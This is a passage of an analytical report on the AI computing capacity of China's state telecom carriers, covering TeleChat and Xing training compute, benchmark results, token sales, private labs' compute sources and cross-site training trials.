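Training compute is harder to estimate for the largest TeleChat3 model. Its published dimensions imply that the experts a token passes through contain about 26 billion parameters, and the rest of the model adds perhaps 10 billion. If it was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took around 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half of TeleChat2's total, even though the model has almost ten times as many parameters overall. Xing4.1-Preview uses 17 billion parameters per token, so matching TeleChat2's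 training compute would have taken 68 trillion tokens.

"Trillion-parameter" is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into training a model. China Telecom has trained models with more parameters since TeleChat2, but it may not have used more compute on any of them.

### How far is that from the frontier?

American labs rarely publish the compute used to train their best models, but the size of their machines allows a rough estimate of what they could use. At an MFU of 40%, the roughly 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in 2025 could have done about 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly 100 times as many as TeleChat2 took. Training runs in 2026 could be larger.

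China Telecom's largest cluster probably peaks at no more than 10 EFLOPS. At TeleChat2's MFU, it would need more than six years to do what Colossus could have done in those 100 days. Better software would help, but a 10 or 20% improvement is small compared with a hundredfold gap.

Reaching the frontier would require training one model on many more cards, and China Telecom has published no run of that size. At least one private company has trained a model on more Chinese chips than China Telecom has. Meituan, best known for food delivery, linked 50,000 domestic accelerators to train its LongCat 2.0 model and finished in June 2026, according to iNews24's *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (2026). That is six times as many as China Telecom used for Xing, although the chips may differ in speed.

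Similar projects at other companies also make China Telecom's achievement look less unusual than it did in 2024. iNews24 reports that ByteDance has pre-trained a model on Chinese chips. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026) reports that in October the AI company iFlytek released a 293-billion-parameter model developed on domestic computing infrastructure. A national project that needed experience with very large runs on Chinese chips would have reason to consider other companies as well as the carriers.

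### Whose expertise is it?

Huawei's role has become more visible with each generation. The TeleChat2 report thanks two Huawei teams at the end. The TeleChat3 report, published five months later in December 2025, lists 17 Huawei employees among its 54 authors. The Xing report describes the project as led by China Telecom in collaboration with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus.

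China Telecom also relies on MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for training models. 智东西 reports that the two companies are now developing MindSpore 3.0 together. This suggests that China Telecom's engineers do more than follow instructions. But if Huawei withdrew its staff or gave priority to another customer, the carrier would probably find it much harder to run a new cluster well.

Huawei could also take what it learned with China Telecom to a private lab without the carrier's involvement. A research group that includes Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and usually takes less compute than that first stage.

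Xing's design also draws heavily on the work of private labs. *中国电信发布星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview 芯片、框架、训练全流程国产化* (杨, 2026) reports that, at the formal launch on 4 December, China Telecom described the data, model and inference as independently developed. According to the technical report, Xing uses two of DeepSeek's published methods for handling long texts, one that compresses the model's record of earlier tokens and another that looks up only the most relevant ones. A third method, from Zhipu, lets several layers share the results of that search.

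China Telecom's engineers adapted these ideas to Huawei's hardware. Ascend 910C chips are strong at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at simpler operations and at moving data to and from memory. The team therefore chose a model with 45 wide layers over one with 60 narrower layers. The two had similar numbers of parameters, but the wider model does more of its computation as large multiplications and trained about 10% faster.

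Using other labs' published work is normal in AI research, but it means China Telecom's record is stronger evidence of engineering ability than of original ideas about how to build better models. A state project trying to overtake the frontier would need both, since it could no longer copy designs that others had tested.

### How the models score

The older scores come from China Telecom itself. Wang and colleagues claimed that T1-115B, a version of TeleChat2 trained to reason step by step, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. In their table, DeepSeek-R1 beat T1 on all four tests.

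| Test | T1-115B | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| AlignBench (requests in Chinese, out of 10) | 8.22 | 7.91 | 8.43 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 80.15 | 79.07 | 83.70 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 83.39 | No score | 88.68 |

The smaller T1, with 35 billion parameters, also scored below Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-32B on all four. OpenAI had released o1-mini in September 2024, so it was no longer hard to beat by the time of the July 2025 report.

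TeleChat3 still trailed leading American models, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*. On several benchmarks, China Telecom's own scores for it were below those of GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI had released for anyone to download, according to a news article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

At least one outside group has tested Xing4.1-Preview. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking organisation, published rankings for agents and coding in November 2026. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with software tools. Xing scored 96.2 in the agent ranking and tied for third with Tencent's Hy3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash tied for first with 96.6.

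These agent scores are too close to show much about which model is better. The coding result is more informative. Xing came third with 73.3, ten points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in fourth, as 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) also reports. But that DeepSeek model was a version from July, and its successor came out in October.

Most of the rivals in the two articles are "Flash" models, which are lighter and cheaper than their developers' best ones. The comparison is fair in size. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as Xing, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to the news aggregator Particle News. China Telecom has therefore caught up with good Chinese models of similar size in two areas, but these scores do not put it level with DeepSeek's best model or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

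The articles name no American model in these rankings either, so the comparison has to be indirect. When DeepSeek launched V4, it estimated that the Pro version was three to six months behind the best closed models. If Xing is weaker than V4-Pro, it is probably further behind than that. This comparison is uncertain because both Xing and the American models have been updated since V4 came out.

China Telecom has published little evidence of how good the model is. At release, the model card, the description that accompanies a downloadable model, had no benchmark scores and listed them as coming with the technical report, according to Local Model Watch's *Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The November report has chapters on the model's design and training and on the cluster's speed, but none on the quality of the model's answers. Anyone can download the model under a permissive licence and test it.

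智东西 tried Xing on five office and programming tasks. The article is promotional, so the faults it mentions are more useful than its praise. When Xing wrote several long documents at once, it did not always keep details consistent. Its code was well organised, but some of the deeper workings could be improved.

Before releasing Xing publicly, the company tried it in TeleAgent, an internal assistant that covers more than 700,000 employees. In one example, a human-resources worker gave the assistant nine PDFs and 13 spreadsheets, and it finished a day's work in 20 minutes. Such use can help the company find faults and improve the model. It also fits what SASAC has asked for better than a race to build the world's most capable AI would.

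### Jiutian and Yuanjing

China Mobile calls its family of models Jiutian, and China Unicom calls its own Yuanjing. Early in the push into AI, MERICS reported that each of the three carriers was spending over 10 billion yuan to buy AI servers and offer language models as a service.

Unlike China Telecom, China Mobile may have trained its early Jiutian models partly or entirely on foreign hardware. At the China Mobile centre that MERICS describes, only 33% of the AI chips were domestic. The company's recent orders of Ascend supernodes make it more likely that it will train future models on Chinese chips, but buying the machines doesn't prove that its engineers can keep thousands of them working on one job.

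Some models the two companies have released are much smaller than Xing. In 2025, China Mobile published JT-Math, for mathematics, and JT-Coder, for programming, with 8 billion parameters each. Models of that size can be useful without a cluster of 10,000 cards.

China Unicom has built on another developer's work at least once. Its Unichat-llama3-Chinese, released in 2024, is Meta's Llama 3, which China Unicom trained further on Chinese text. Further training is a cheap way to get a useful model because Meta had already paid for the most expensive stage, but it gives a company much less practice in running a large cluster than training from scratch does. This one release doesn't show how China Unicom made the rest of the Yuanjing family.

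Articles in 智东西 and 量子位 list only the top few models from SuperCLUE's November rankings, and neither Jiutian nor Yuanjing is among them. Most of the evidence that a carrier can run a long training job on thousands of Chinese chips therefore comes from China Telecom, and the team involved included many people from Huawei.

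## Who uses the carriers' compute, and do private labs depend on it?

The carriers use their AI compute to serve paying customers, many of them government bodies and state companies, and increasingly to sell access to AI models, many of which come from private labs. But the labs seem to do their most important work elsewhere. Published accounts of the leading labs do not mention any of them training its main model on a carrier's machines.

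### What the machines do now

None of the three carriers publishes a breakdown of its AI compute by use, but China Mobile's accounts roughly show what customers pay for. The company earns more than three times as much from data centres, where tenants often keep their own servers, as from intelligent computing services.

The carriers' cloud services mainly serve government and state-owned companies, according to MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*. The most detailed example in *Operator Best Practices* (2025), a collection of case studies from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, is Kunlun, the language model of China National Petroleum (CNPC). Kunlun carries CNPC's brand, but China Mobile built much of the technology, including an 80-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and other data, and a platform that assigns chips to jobs.

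More than 80 tasks run on that platform, some for training and some for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). One application helps staff answer customers' calls. Another monitors an oil-distillation unit and warns operators when its readings are about to fluctuate. The case study doesn't specify how many of the chips belong to China Mobile and how many to CNPC.

The other two carriers have similar customers. China Telecom's education platform helps more than 2,000 schools with grading, and China Unicom's software checks the quality of medical images for 230 institutions. This work consists of many small requests that scattered machines can handle, so a national project that took over the carriers' bigger clusters might not disrupt it much.

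The carriers also train their own models. China Telecom's latest training run used 8,192 cards. If each card performs 500 to 1,000 trillion operations a second, that would be 6 to 12% of the company's own compute. China Mobile has developed more than 50 industry-specific models, according to The Star, but most such models need far less training than a general one.

### From data plans to token plans

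In May 2026, the carriers became the first telecom operators to sell AI by the token, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Telcos and the AI token economy* (2026). Customers buy an allowance of tokens (pieces of text) much as they buy mobile data. Cheng's *Telecom giants launch AI token services* (2026) reported that China Telecom announced national trial plans on 17 May, with allowances of up to 150 million tokens a month for small businesses and developers.

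Prices vary widely. The table combines Cheng's figures with those for Beijing Mobile and Shanghai Telecom from Huanqiu (2026).

| Offer | Price | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, national consumer plan | 9.9 yuan a month for 10 million tokens | 0.99 |
| China Mobile in Beijing, for customers with a cloud computer | 24.99 yuan a month for 10 million | 2.50 |
| China Mobile in Shanghai | 1 yuan for 400,000 | 2.50 |
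| China Telecom in Shanghai, using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 1 yuan for about 250,000 input tokens | 4.00 |

These prices are for different products, since a large model's tokens cost more to produce than a small model's.

China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said its customers used more than 120 trillion tokens in October 2026, a 15-fold increase since the start of the year, Caixin reported. That is about 3.9 trillion a day, compared with 140 trillion a day for the whole country in March, according to the National Data Administration. If the two counts are comparable, China Telecom's October use was less than 3% of the March national total, and its share of the October total was probably lower.

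A rough calculation shows how many machines this takes. Answering a request takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model like Xing4.1-Preview, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, 120 trillion tokens would take:

2 × 17 billion × 120 trillion = 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That monthly total is more than half the arithmetic used to train TeleChat2. Spread evenly over October, it comes to 1.5 EFLOPS of useful work. Chips usually run at a lower share of their peak speed when answering requests than when training. At 20% of peak, the work would need about 8 EFLOPS of peak capacity, or 11% of China Telecom's own compute. With a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it would need 17 EFLOPS, or 23%.

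The true share could be lower, because services often reuse stored results from earlier in a conversation and other companies' machines may process some of the tokens. Even so, token sales have probably grown from a minor use of China Telecom's machines to a substantial one within a year.

The tokens bring in little money for their volume. At the national consumer price, 120 trillion tokens would sell for about 120 million yuan. By comparison, China Telecom's revenue from intelligent services averaged around 800 million yuan a month over the first ten months of 2026. Some customers pay more than the consumer price, but the token total may also include free use.

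China Mobile has reorganised around the same business. In June it set up a Token Office to handle pricing, product updates, sales channels and compliance for the whole group, according to Caixin's *中国移动设立集团级Token办公室 推进算力商业化* (2026). In February it had created its Office of Computing Power and turned its digital-intelligence department into a business division. A rumour that top group leaders would run the Token Office directly remains unconfirmed, according to Yang's *独家丨中国移动确认设立Token办公室* (2026).

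In August, China Mobile's executives said they had piloted token prices in several provinces and would introduce a single national tariff, according to TMTPost's *中国移动：将推出全国统一的Token套餐资费*. They had also set aside a pool of compute for the platform that serves these customers, but did not give its size.

### Whose models answer the requests?

China Telecom relies more on its own models than China Mobile does. It bundles TeleChat with DeepSeek in its token plans, while China Mobile acts as a marketplace for other companies' models, according to ABI Research's *China's Telecoms Industry Giants Introduce AI Token Subscriptions*. STL Partners' *From showcase to shelf* (2026) reports that China Telecom's office assistant, TeleAgent, uses the company's model by default and offers open-source models as a paid extra.

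China Mobile launched its marketplace, the Mobile Model Management Platform (MoMA), in May 2026. It gives customers access to more than 300 models through one connection. The models include China Mobile's own Jiutian, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Zhipu's GLM.

Routing software sits between the customer and the models and picks a model for each task, using more than 30 strategies that weigh cost, speed, privacy and other factors. It could send a request to summarise an email to a small, cheap model and a difficult programming job to a large one. If a model fails, the software switches to another within milliseconds. China Mobile claims that routing cuts the cost of each token by 30%, but STL Partners found the company's savings figures hard to verify.

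Neither carrier reveals how many tokens each model handles, so DeepSeek and Qwen could handle most of them even if a platform lists 300 models. A model listed on MoMA also may not run on China Mobile's chips. Qiu Baohua, who runs market operations at China Mobile, described three ways of getting models, according to GMT8 Press' *China Mobile's Qiu Baohua* (2026).

| How China Mobile gets the model | Whose machines run it | What the lab needs from China Mobile |
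|---|---|---|
| Connects to a closed model | Probably the developer's | Customers |
| Downloads an open model | China Mobile's | Nothing, though it may want a share of revenue |
| Deploys a closed model jointly with its developer | Probably China Mobile's, at least in part | Customers and some compute |

A lab could come to rely on a carrier's machines only through joint deployment, and even then it could serve its other customers from elsewhere. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so the lab may have no part in how a carrier runs the model. Cao reported in *China's 3 big telecoms operators rush to integrate DeepSeek models* that all three carriers added DeepSeek's models to their services after the lab became famous. This gave DeepSeek more users but did not mean it was renting any of the carriers' chips.

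A test on China Mobile's live network in Hubei province shows that other companies' models can run on a carrier's Chinese chips. Engineers ran MiniMax M2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 with software for Ascend chips on simulated inputs of 8,000 to 190,000 tokens. Storing and reusing earlier results cut M2.5's wait for the first token by 26 to 62%, according to the Telecoms Chamber. The test covered only serving finished models, so it doesn't show whether either lab trains on such machines.

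### Where the private labs get their compute

The best evidence on leases comes from the prospectuses that Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish before listing in Hong Kong. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own. It has rented from at least eight cloud suppliers, five of them Chinese, two based in Singapore and one incorporated in both countries, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. MiniMax's prospectus identifies the suppliers only by letter, so some of the Chinese ones could be carriers.

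Zhipu bought some hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all Chinese cloud companies. Its bill for computing services rose from 20 million yuan in 2022 to 1.15 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the brokerage GF Securities (2026). That was 72% of its research spending and six times its revenue for the half-year. Zhipu depends on rented compute, but its suppliers kept changing, which suggests that it could replace any one of them.

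| Lab | Main compute described in public | Known link to a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Nvidia chips for its largest models, and a planned Ascend site of its own | All three carriers host its models |
| Moonshot | About 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba for Kimi K3 | China Telecom in Shanghai sells use of Kimi K2.5 |
| Zhipu | Rented from changing cloud suppliers | Sells models to a China Telecom branch |
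| MiniMax | Rented from at least eight suppliers | China Mobile's network hosted a test of its model |

Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, provided the chips on which Moonshot developed Kimi K3, according to Bloomberg's sources as cited in Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026). Chinese labs have also leased clusters of Nvidia chips abroad, TechSpot reports, which gives them a source of compute that no Chinese carrier controls.

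DeepSeek is building its own site in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, more than twice as many cards as in China Mobile's two big autumn orders. It intends to use them to answer requests and has no current plans to train models on them. Liu and Osawa reported in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* that DeepSeek decided to use Huawei chips to train some smaller models but kept Nvidia's for its largest. The carriers mostly buy Chinese chips, so they are poorly placed to take over the training of DeepSeek's largest models.

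The new site is still a plan, and its schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei falls behind, DeepSeek may have to rent compute, perhaps from a carrier. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, has already completed a data centre for Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business.

In July 2026, demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the limit of the company's computing clusters within 48 hours of a surge in use, and on 19 July Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. In China Electronics News, two engineers at the China Industrial Internet Research Institute said Moonshot might have misjudged demand, but they also blamed a shortage of advanced chips, the uneven spread of computing centres and the difficulty of running one service on several kinds of chip.

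Moonshot ran short of compute even though China had more than 2,000 EFLOPS of AI compute. If the carriers had had plenty of suitable machines free, Moonshot could have rented some and reopened quickly. Its shortage is therefore good evidence that it couldn't fall back on the carriers, either because their machines were busy or because its model didn't run well on them. Moonshot would have badly wanted any large block of suitable chips that a carrier could offer.

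### Shares in labs and chip companies

City governments and internet companies are more prominent investors in the private labs than the carriers are. DIGITIMES reports that Zhipu's backers include funds connected to Beijing and Hangzhou, along with Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent also invested in MiniMax before its listing.

The clearest exception is the AI company iFlytek. China Mobile bought 15% of it in 2012 and was its largest single shareholder for years, although later share issues reduced the stake. iFlytek led China's market for large language models in 2024 with 9.4% of revenue, according to figures in Zhipu's prospectus, but that was before DeepSeek's models spread through Chinese companies. A stake of this size gives China Mobile some influence over iFlytek, but not enough to decide what it trains.

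China Mobile's parent also owns part of Dahua, the server supplier. But the carriers probably have more influence over chipmakers as customers than as shareholders. MLex reports that China Mobile uses Biren's chips in Hohhot and Cambricon's in Harbin. Both designers are much smaller than Huawei, so losing a carrier's orders would hurt them more.

China Mobile may make more deals. Eastmoney's *中国移动计划2027年继续加大算力投资* (2026) reports that its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, said the company would expand its investment partnerships in chips, models and robotics in 2027. He named no targets. If China Mobile took a large stake in a leading lab and the lab signed a long lease on one of the company's clusters, their tie would be much closer than any now public.

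### Landlords or gatekeepers?

The carriers may have leverage over private labs, because labs short of compute will go along with what the state wants in return for machines. Or the carriers may have a lot of unused capacity and need the labs' models to attract customers.

Hosting gives the state real leverage over a lab only if the carrier supplies a large part of the lab's compute and the lab could not replace it before its work suffered. Renting 2,000 cards for a month does not make a lab this dependent, but renting most of its training cluster for three years might, especially if its engineers had spent months adapting their software to the chips.

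Public evidence does not show that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax depends on the carriers' compute. Zhipu or MiniMax could still depend on it through an undisclosed lease, since their suppliers are unnamed. This is less likely for Moonshot, because Alibaba supplied much of the computing capacity behind its Kimi models.

The carriers' token business better fits the view of them as landlords. China Telecom's Shanghai branch uses a Moonshot model as its example of what credits will buy, and China Mobile promotes MoMA by naming other companies' models. Yang questions how the carriers can keep control of prices when their plans combine their own models with those of DeepSeek and Zhipu. *流量生意之外，中国移动开始争夺Token机会* (Li, 2026) found in November that the industry had no settled way to divide token revenue among chip owners, model developers and carriers.

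Some labs can demand a large share of the revenue from hosting their models. In August, Moonshot was seeking 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3. That is about the same share it offers other large users of its open models, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). It is not publicly known whether any carrier pays Moonshot on those terms. A lab that badly needed its hosts' machines would be in a weaker position to ask for so much.

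The carriers also have some bargaining power. A lab cannot take back an open model that a carrier has already downloaded, so the carrier depends on the lab mainly for the next version. Routing also makes models easier to replace. If Zhipu raised its prices, China Mobile could send more requests to Qwen, except when customers had asked for Zhipu's GLM by name.

The carriers probably influence the labs most through their access to customers and their own purchases of models. They bill hundreds of millions of people directly, and China Telecom plans to require phones to support its own AI agent before it will sell them in large numbers. A China Telecom branch in Ningxia was almost certainly Zhipu's second-biggest customer in 2025, according to ChinaTalk. In the first nine months of that year, telecom companies provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own systems,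 and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. These installations make up most of Zhipu's revenue, so losing its state customers would hurt the company even if it rented no chips from the carriers.

The carriers could gain more leverage over the labs they host as they install their new supernodes. Labs that have trained on Nvidia chips may need large Ascend clusters if American controls tighten or they lose access to machines abroad, and the carriers will own some of the biggest. But DeepSeek and Zhipu are already preparing their own sites, and Alibaba can keep supplying the labs it invests in. Smaller labs without a rich investor or the money to build are therefore the most likely to become dependent on the carriers.

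## Could the carriers' machines be joined for one large training run?

The carriers could probably join a few of their sites for one training run, but the usable compute would be far less than their EFLOPS totals suggest. If every machine were free and perfectly connected, China Mobile's whole fleet could do about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Realistic deductions leave about a tenth of that. One new cluster of around 50,000 cards could do more, and China Mobile is already buying enough cards to build one.

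### Why EFLOPS totals overstate training capacity

To train a model on thousands of cards, engineers usually run many copies of it in parallel, each on different text. At the end of each step, the copies average their updates, which are small changes to the parameters computed from each copy's text. No copy can start the next step until it receives the average, so one slow machine or link delays all the others.

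Engineers also have to divide a large model among many cards, which exchange results during each training step. How often the cards do so depends on how the model is split.

| What the cards divide | When they exchange results | Could the exchange cross between cities? |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic inside a layer | Several times per layer | No |
| The experts in a mixture-of-experts model | In every layer that has experts | Not at a useful speed |
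| The layers (a pipeline) | Whenever a batch moves to the next group of layers | Yes, with careful scheduling |
| The training text | Once per step | Yes, over a fast link |

Liu and colleagues report that China Telecom's engineers keep the first kind of exchange inside a single server because even the network between neighbouring servers would slow it down.

Joining machines in distant cities adds delay. On the server maker Sugon's network, a message passes through three switches in under a microsecond, according to 李 (2026), in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地*. Xinhua reports that a signal takes at least 3.5 milliseconds to travel from Hohhot to Beijing, which is at least 3,500 times as long. That delay hardly matters if the machines exchange data once in a 40-second training step, but it would slow training severely if they had to do so in every layer of the model.

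The capacity of the lines between cities is the other limit. The journal article *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* (2024) describes a cluster of 18,432 Chinese cards that average their results at over 35 gigabytes a second, which by the usual convention is the speed for each card. A 400-gigabit line between cities carries 50 gigabytes a second, which all the cards at a site would have to share.

Even inside one building, communication takes 30 to 50% of the time in large training runs, according to 李. The article promotes Sugon's network equipment, so 李 has a reason to stress the problem. It also gives a typical model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 38 to 43%, the same range Meta published for Llama 3, so the figure may not come from Chinese data centres.

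Many jobs avoid these limits because they need few cards. Xinhua reports that a Shanghai hospital uses 16 Ascend cards to train and run a model that helps diagnose 19 common cancers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, writes in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that centres with a few hundred PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS) are enough to run models and train small ones. Training a large general model from scratch, it says, takes a high-end cluster of 10,000 cards. Much of the carriers' capacity is therefore useful to customers but of little help to a frontier project.

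### The most that pooling could achieve

China Mobile reported 107 EFLOPS in July 2026. At an MFU of 35%, close to what China Telecom achieved with TeleChat2 at one site, 100 days of training would give:

107 × 10¹⁸ operations a second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations

All three carriers together, with about 230 EFLOPS, would reach 7 × 10²⁶.

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. On these ideal assumptions, China Mobile could have done about two-thirds of that computation. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably several times bigger, although the labs don't publish the numbers.

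The ideal assumptions are far from true. The table below removes the machines that China Mobile would struggle to use.

| Deduction | EFLOPS left | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Remove rented machines (46% of the fleet in mid-2025) | 58 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Keep only large clusters (assumed to be half of the rest) | 29 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Free half of those from other work | 14.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
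| Lose 15% of the speed to distance and mixed chips | 14.5 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |

Only the first deduction uses a figure from China Mobile, which is more than a year old. The 15% comes from a China Unicom trial described below. The other two are guesses, although China Telecom's 10,000-card clusters also make up very roughly half of its compute.

The result is about five times the compute behind TeleChat2 and 7% of the estimate for Grok 4. A determined planner could raise the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ by keeping the rented machines and moving every customer off the large clusters, but this is still less than half of the upper bound.

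### 45 seconds on a 400-gigabit line

Suppose two sites each train a copy of China Telecom's largest TeleChat3 model, which has 1.119 trillion parameters. After each step, they have to exchange updates for all of them. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, one full set comes to about 2.2 terabytes:

1.119 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 400 billion bits a second = 45 seconds

A training step takes about as long as the exchange. Liu and colleagues measured 40 seconds per step for a 438-billion-parameter version on 4,096 devices. If each step of the trillion-parameter model took the same time and the cards sat idle during the exchange, they would be computing for less than half of the run. Engineers can avoid some of this idle time by sending the updates for finished layers while the cards work on the rest.

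Adding more sites makes each exchange longer. In the usual method, each of *C* sites sends 2 × (*C* − 1) / *C* full sets of updates. That is one set for two sites but 1.67 for six, which would take 75 seconds on the same line.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially poorly suited to training across distant sites, because the sites have to exchange updates for every expert, even though each token uses only a few. TeleChat2 probably took more computation to train than the largest TeleChat3 model, but it has only 115 billion parameters, so its updates would cross the line in under five seconds.

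Faster links would help, and the carriers can provide them more easily than most because they own the fibre. Xinhua reports that China Unicom has finished 400-gigabit trunk lines across Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. A fibre can carry many such channels at once. In one trial, China Telecom used a link of 3.2 terabits a second. That speed would cut the 45 seconds to less than six.

Over long distances, a line's useful speed can fall well below its rated speed, because lost data has to be sent again. China Electronics News reported that by April 2025 China Mobile had moved data over 5,000 kilometres at 70 gigabits a second, in what the carrier called the world's longest-distance test of this kind. At that speed, the trillion-parameter exchange would take more than four minutes.

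Engineers can also put the first half of the model's layers at one site and the second half at the other. The sites then exchange the intermediate results for each token instead of the updates. With TeleChat2's batch of 6 million tokens and TeleChat3's layer width of 5,120 numbers, each step would send about 61 gigabytes in each direction, which would take about 1.2 seconds on a 400-gigabit line.

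The drawback is that each site has to wait for the other's results, as in any pipeline. In *GeoPipe*, Zhang (2025) used Huawei's Ascend system to test a schedule that sends data between data centres while the cards compute. The schedule cut the share of time the cards sat idle by up to 79%.

### Exchanging updates less often

Another family of methods lets the sites work alone for longer. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then sends only the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, apply the result and all start again from the same updated model.

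With 500 steps of 40 seconds between exchanges, two sites working on the trillion-parameter model would train for more than five and a half hours and then spend 45 seconds on the exchange. Exchanges would take up only about 0.2% of their time.

The drawback is that the copies diverge as they train on different text, and their average is usually worse than one model trained on all of the text. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) tested the method on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Four groups of machines on different continents trained for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges, the model lagged behind the stronger of two ordinary runs and only gradually caught up.

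A China Mobile subsidiary in Suzhou has since tried a similar approach on a model almost 100 times as large. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why infrequent exchanges are not enough on a slow line. Three sites training a 100-billion-parameter model with 32-bit numbers would each have to send about 533 gigabytes per exchange, which takes 1.18 hours at one gigabit a second. With 500 one-second steps between exchanges, the cards would work for about eight minutes and then wait for an hour.

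The team added two remedies. The sites keep training during each exchange, so they always apply slightly old updates. They also compress the updates, partly by storing each number in four bits. The team trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 Nvidia A800 chips and used software to limit the links between groups to one gigabit a second.

| Method | Tokens per second | Loss after 4,000 steps |
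|---|---|---|
| Exchange everything at every step | 10.4 | 3.90 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |
| DiLoCoX without training during exchanges | 2,197 | 4.15 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Qi and colleagues call the difference between 4.20 and 3.90 negligible, but that understates it. The model with a loss of 4.20 gave the correct token about a quarter less probability on average. The test was also short and used a small dataset, so the gap could grow or shrink over a full run.

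The full method was 357 times as fast as ordinary training, which hardly works at all on such a slow line. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its 3,728 tokens a second would use only about 5% of the chips' peak speed. A carrier with 400-gigabit lines would not need such drastic compression and could exchange updates more often, with less loss of quality.

### What the carriers have tried

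A cluster of 100,000 cards puts a heavy load on one site's power supply and supporting equipment, as Purple Mountain Laboratories explains in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025). Chinese engineers therefore have a practical reason to work on linking smaller clusters, which would spread that load.

China Telecom has published the most detailed trials. In one, 1,024 GPUs trained a 175-billion-parameter model over 120 kilometres of fibre in Tianjin, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. China Telecom then extended the fibre to 500 kilometres and used a 177-billion-parameter model, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li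 and colleagues, 2026), a paper from China Telecom and Huawei, describes a 120-kilometre test, also with 1,024 GPUs, that may overlap with the first trial.

China Unicom went further by joining four sites with three types of chip. Xinhua puts the distance at 2,000 kilometres but doesn't report efficiency. The only published efficiency figures are in *China Unicom Reaches 45 EFLOPS in AI Computing, Plans 17.5B Yuan Investment*, a short Daily News summary of a company announcement.

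A state research network called the Future Network Test Facility opened in December 2025 and links around 40 cities. Its leaders report almost no loss of speed over 2,000 kilometres, according to Particle News' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities*.

| Trial | Distance | Cards | Parameters | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Tianjin | 120 km of looped fibre | 1,024 | 175 billion | Over 95% |
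| China Telecom and Huawei | 120 km | 1,024 | Not stated | 97% |
| China Telecom, Tianjin and Beijing | 500 km of looped fibre | 1,024 | 177 billion | 97–99% |
| China Unicom, three chip types | About 2,000 km | Not stated | 10 billion | 90% |
| China Unicom, three chip types | About 2,000 km | Not stated | 100 billion | 85% |
| Future Network Test Facility | About 2,000 km | Not stated | Not stated | 98% |

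These percentages compare joined sites with a single site, not with the chips' peak speed. If a model reaches an MFU of 34% at one site, a result of 97% means an MFU of about 33% across two sites.

The 500-kilometre trial linked two sites less than 100 kilometres apart, Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing. China Telecom lengthened the path by sending the signal back and forth. This was a fair test of delay, but it did not test a line that crosses several provinces and carries other customers' traffic.

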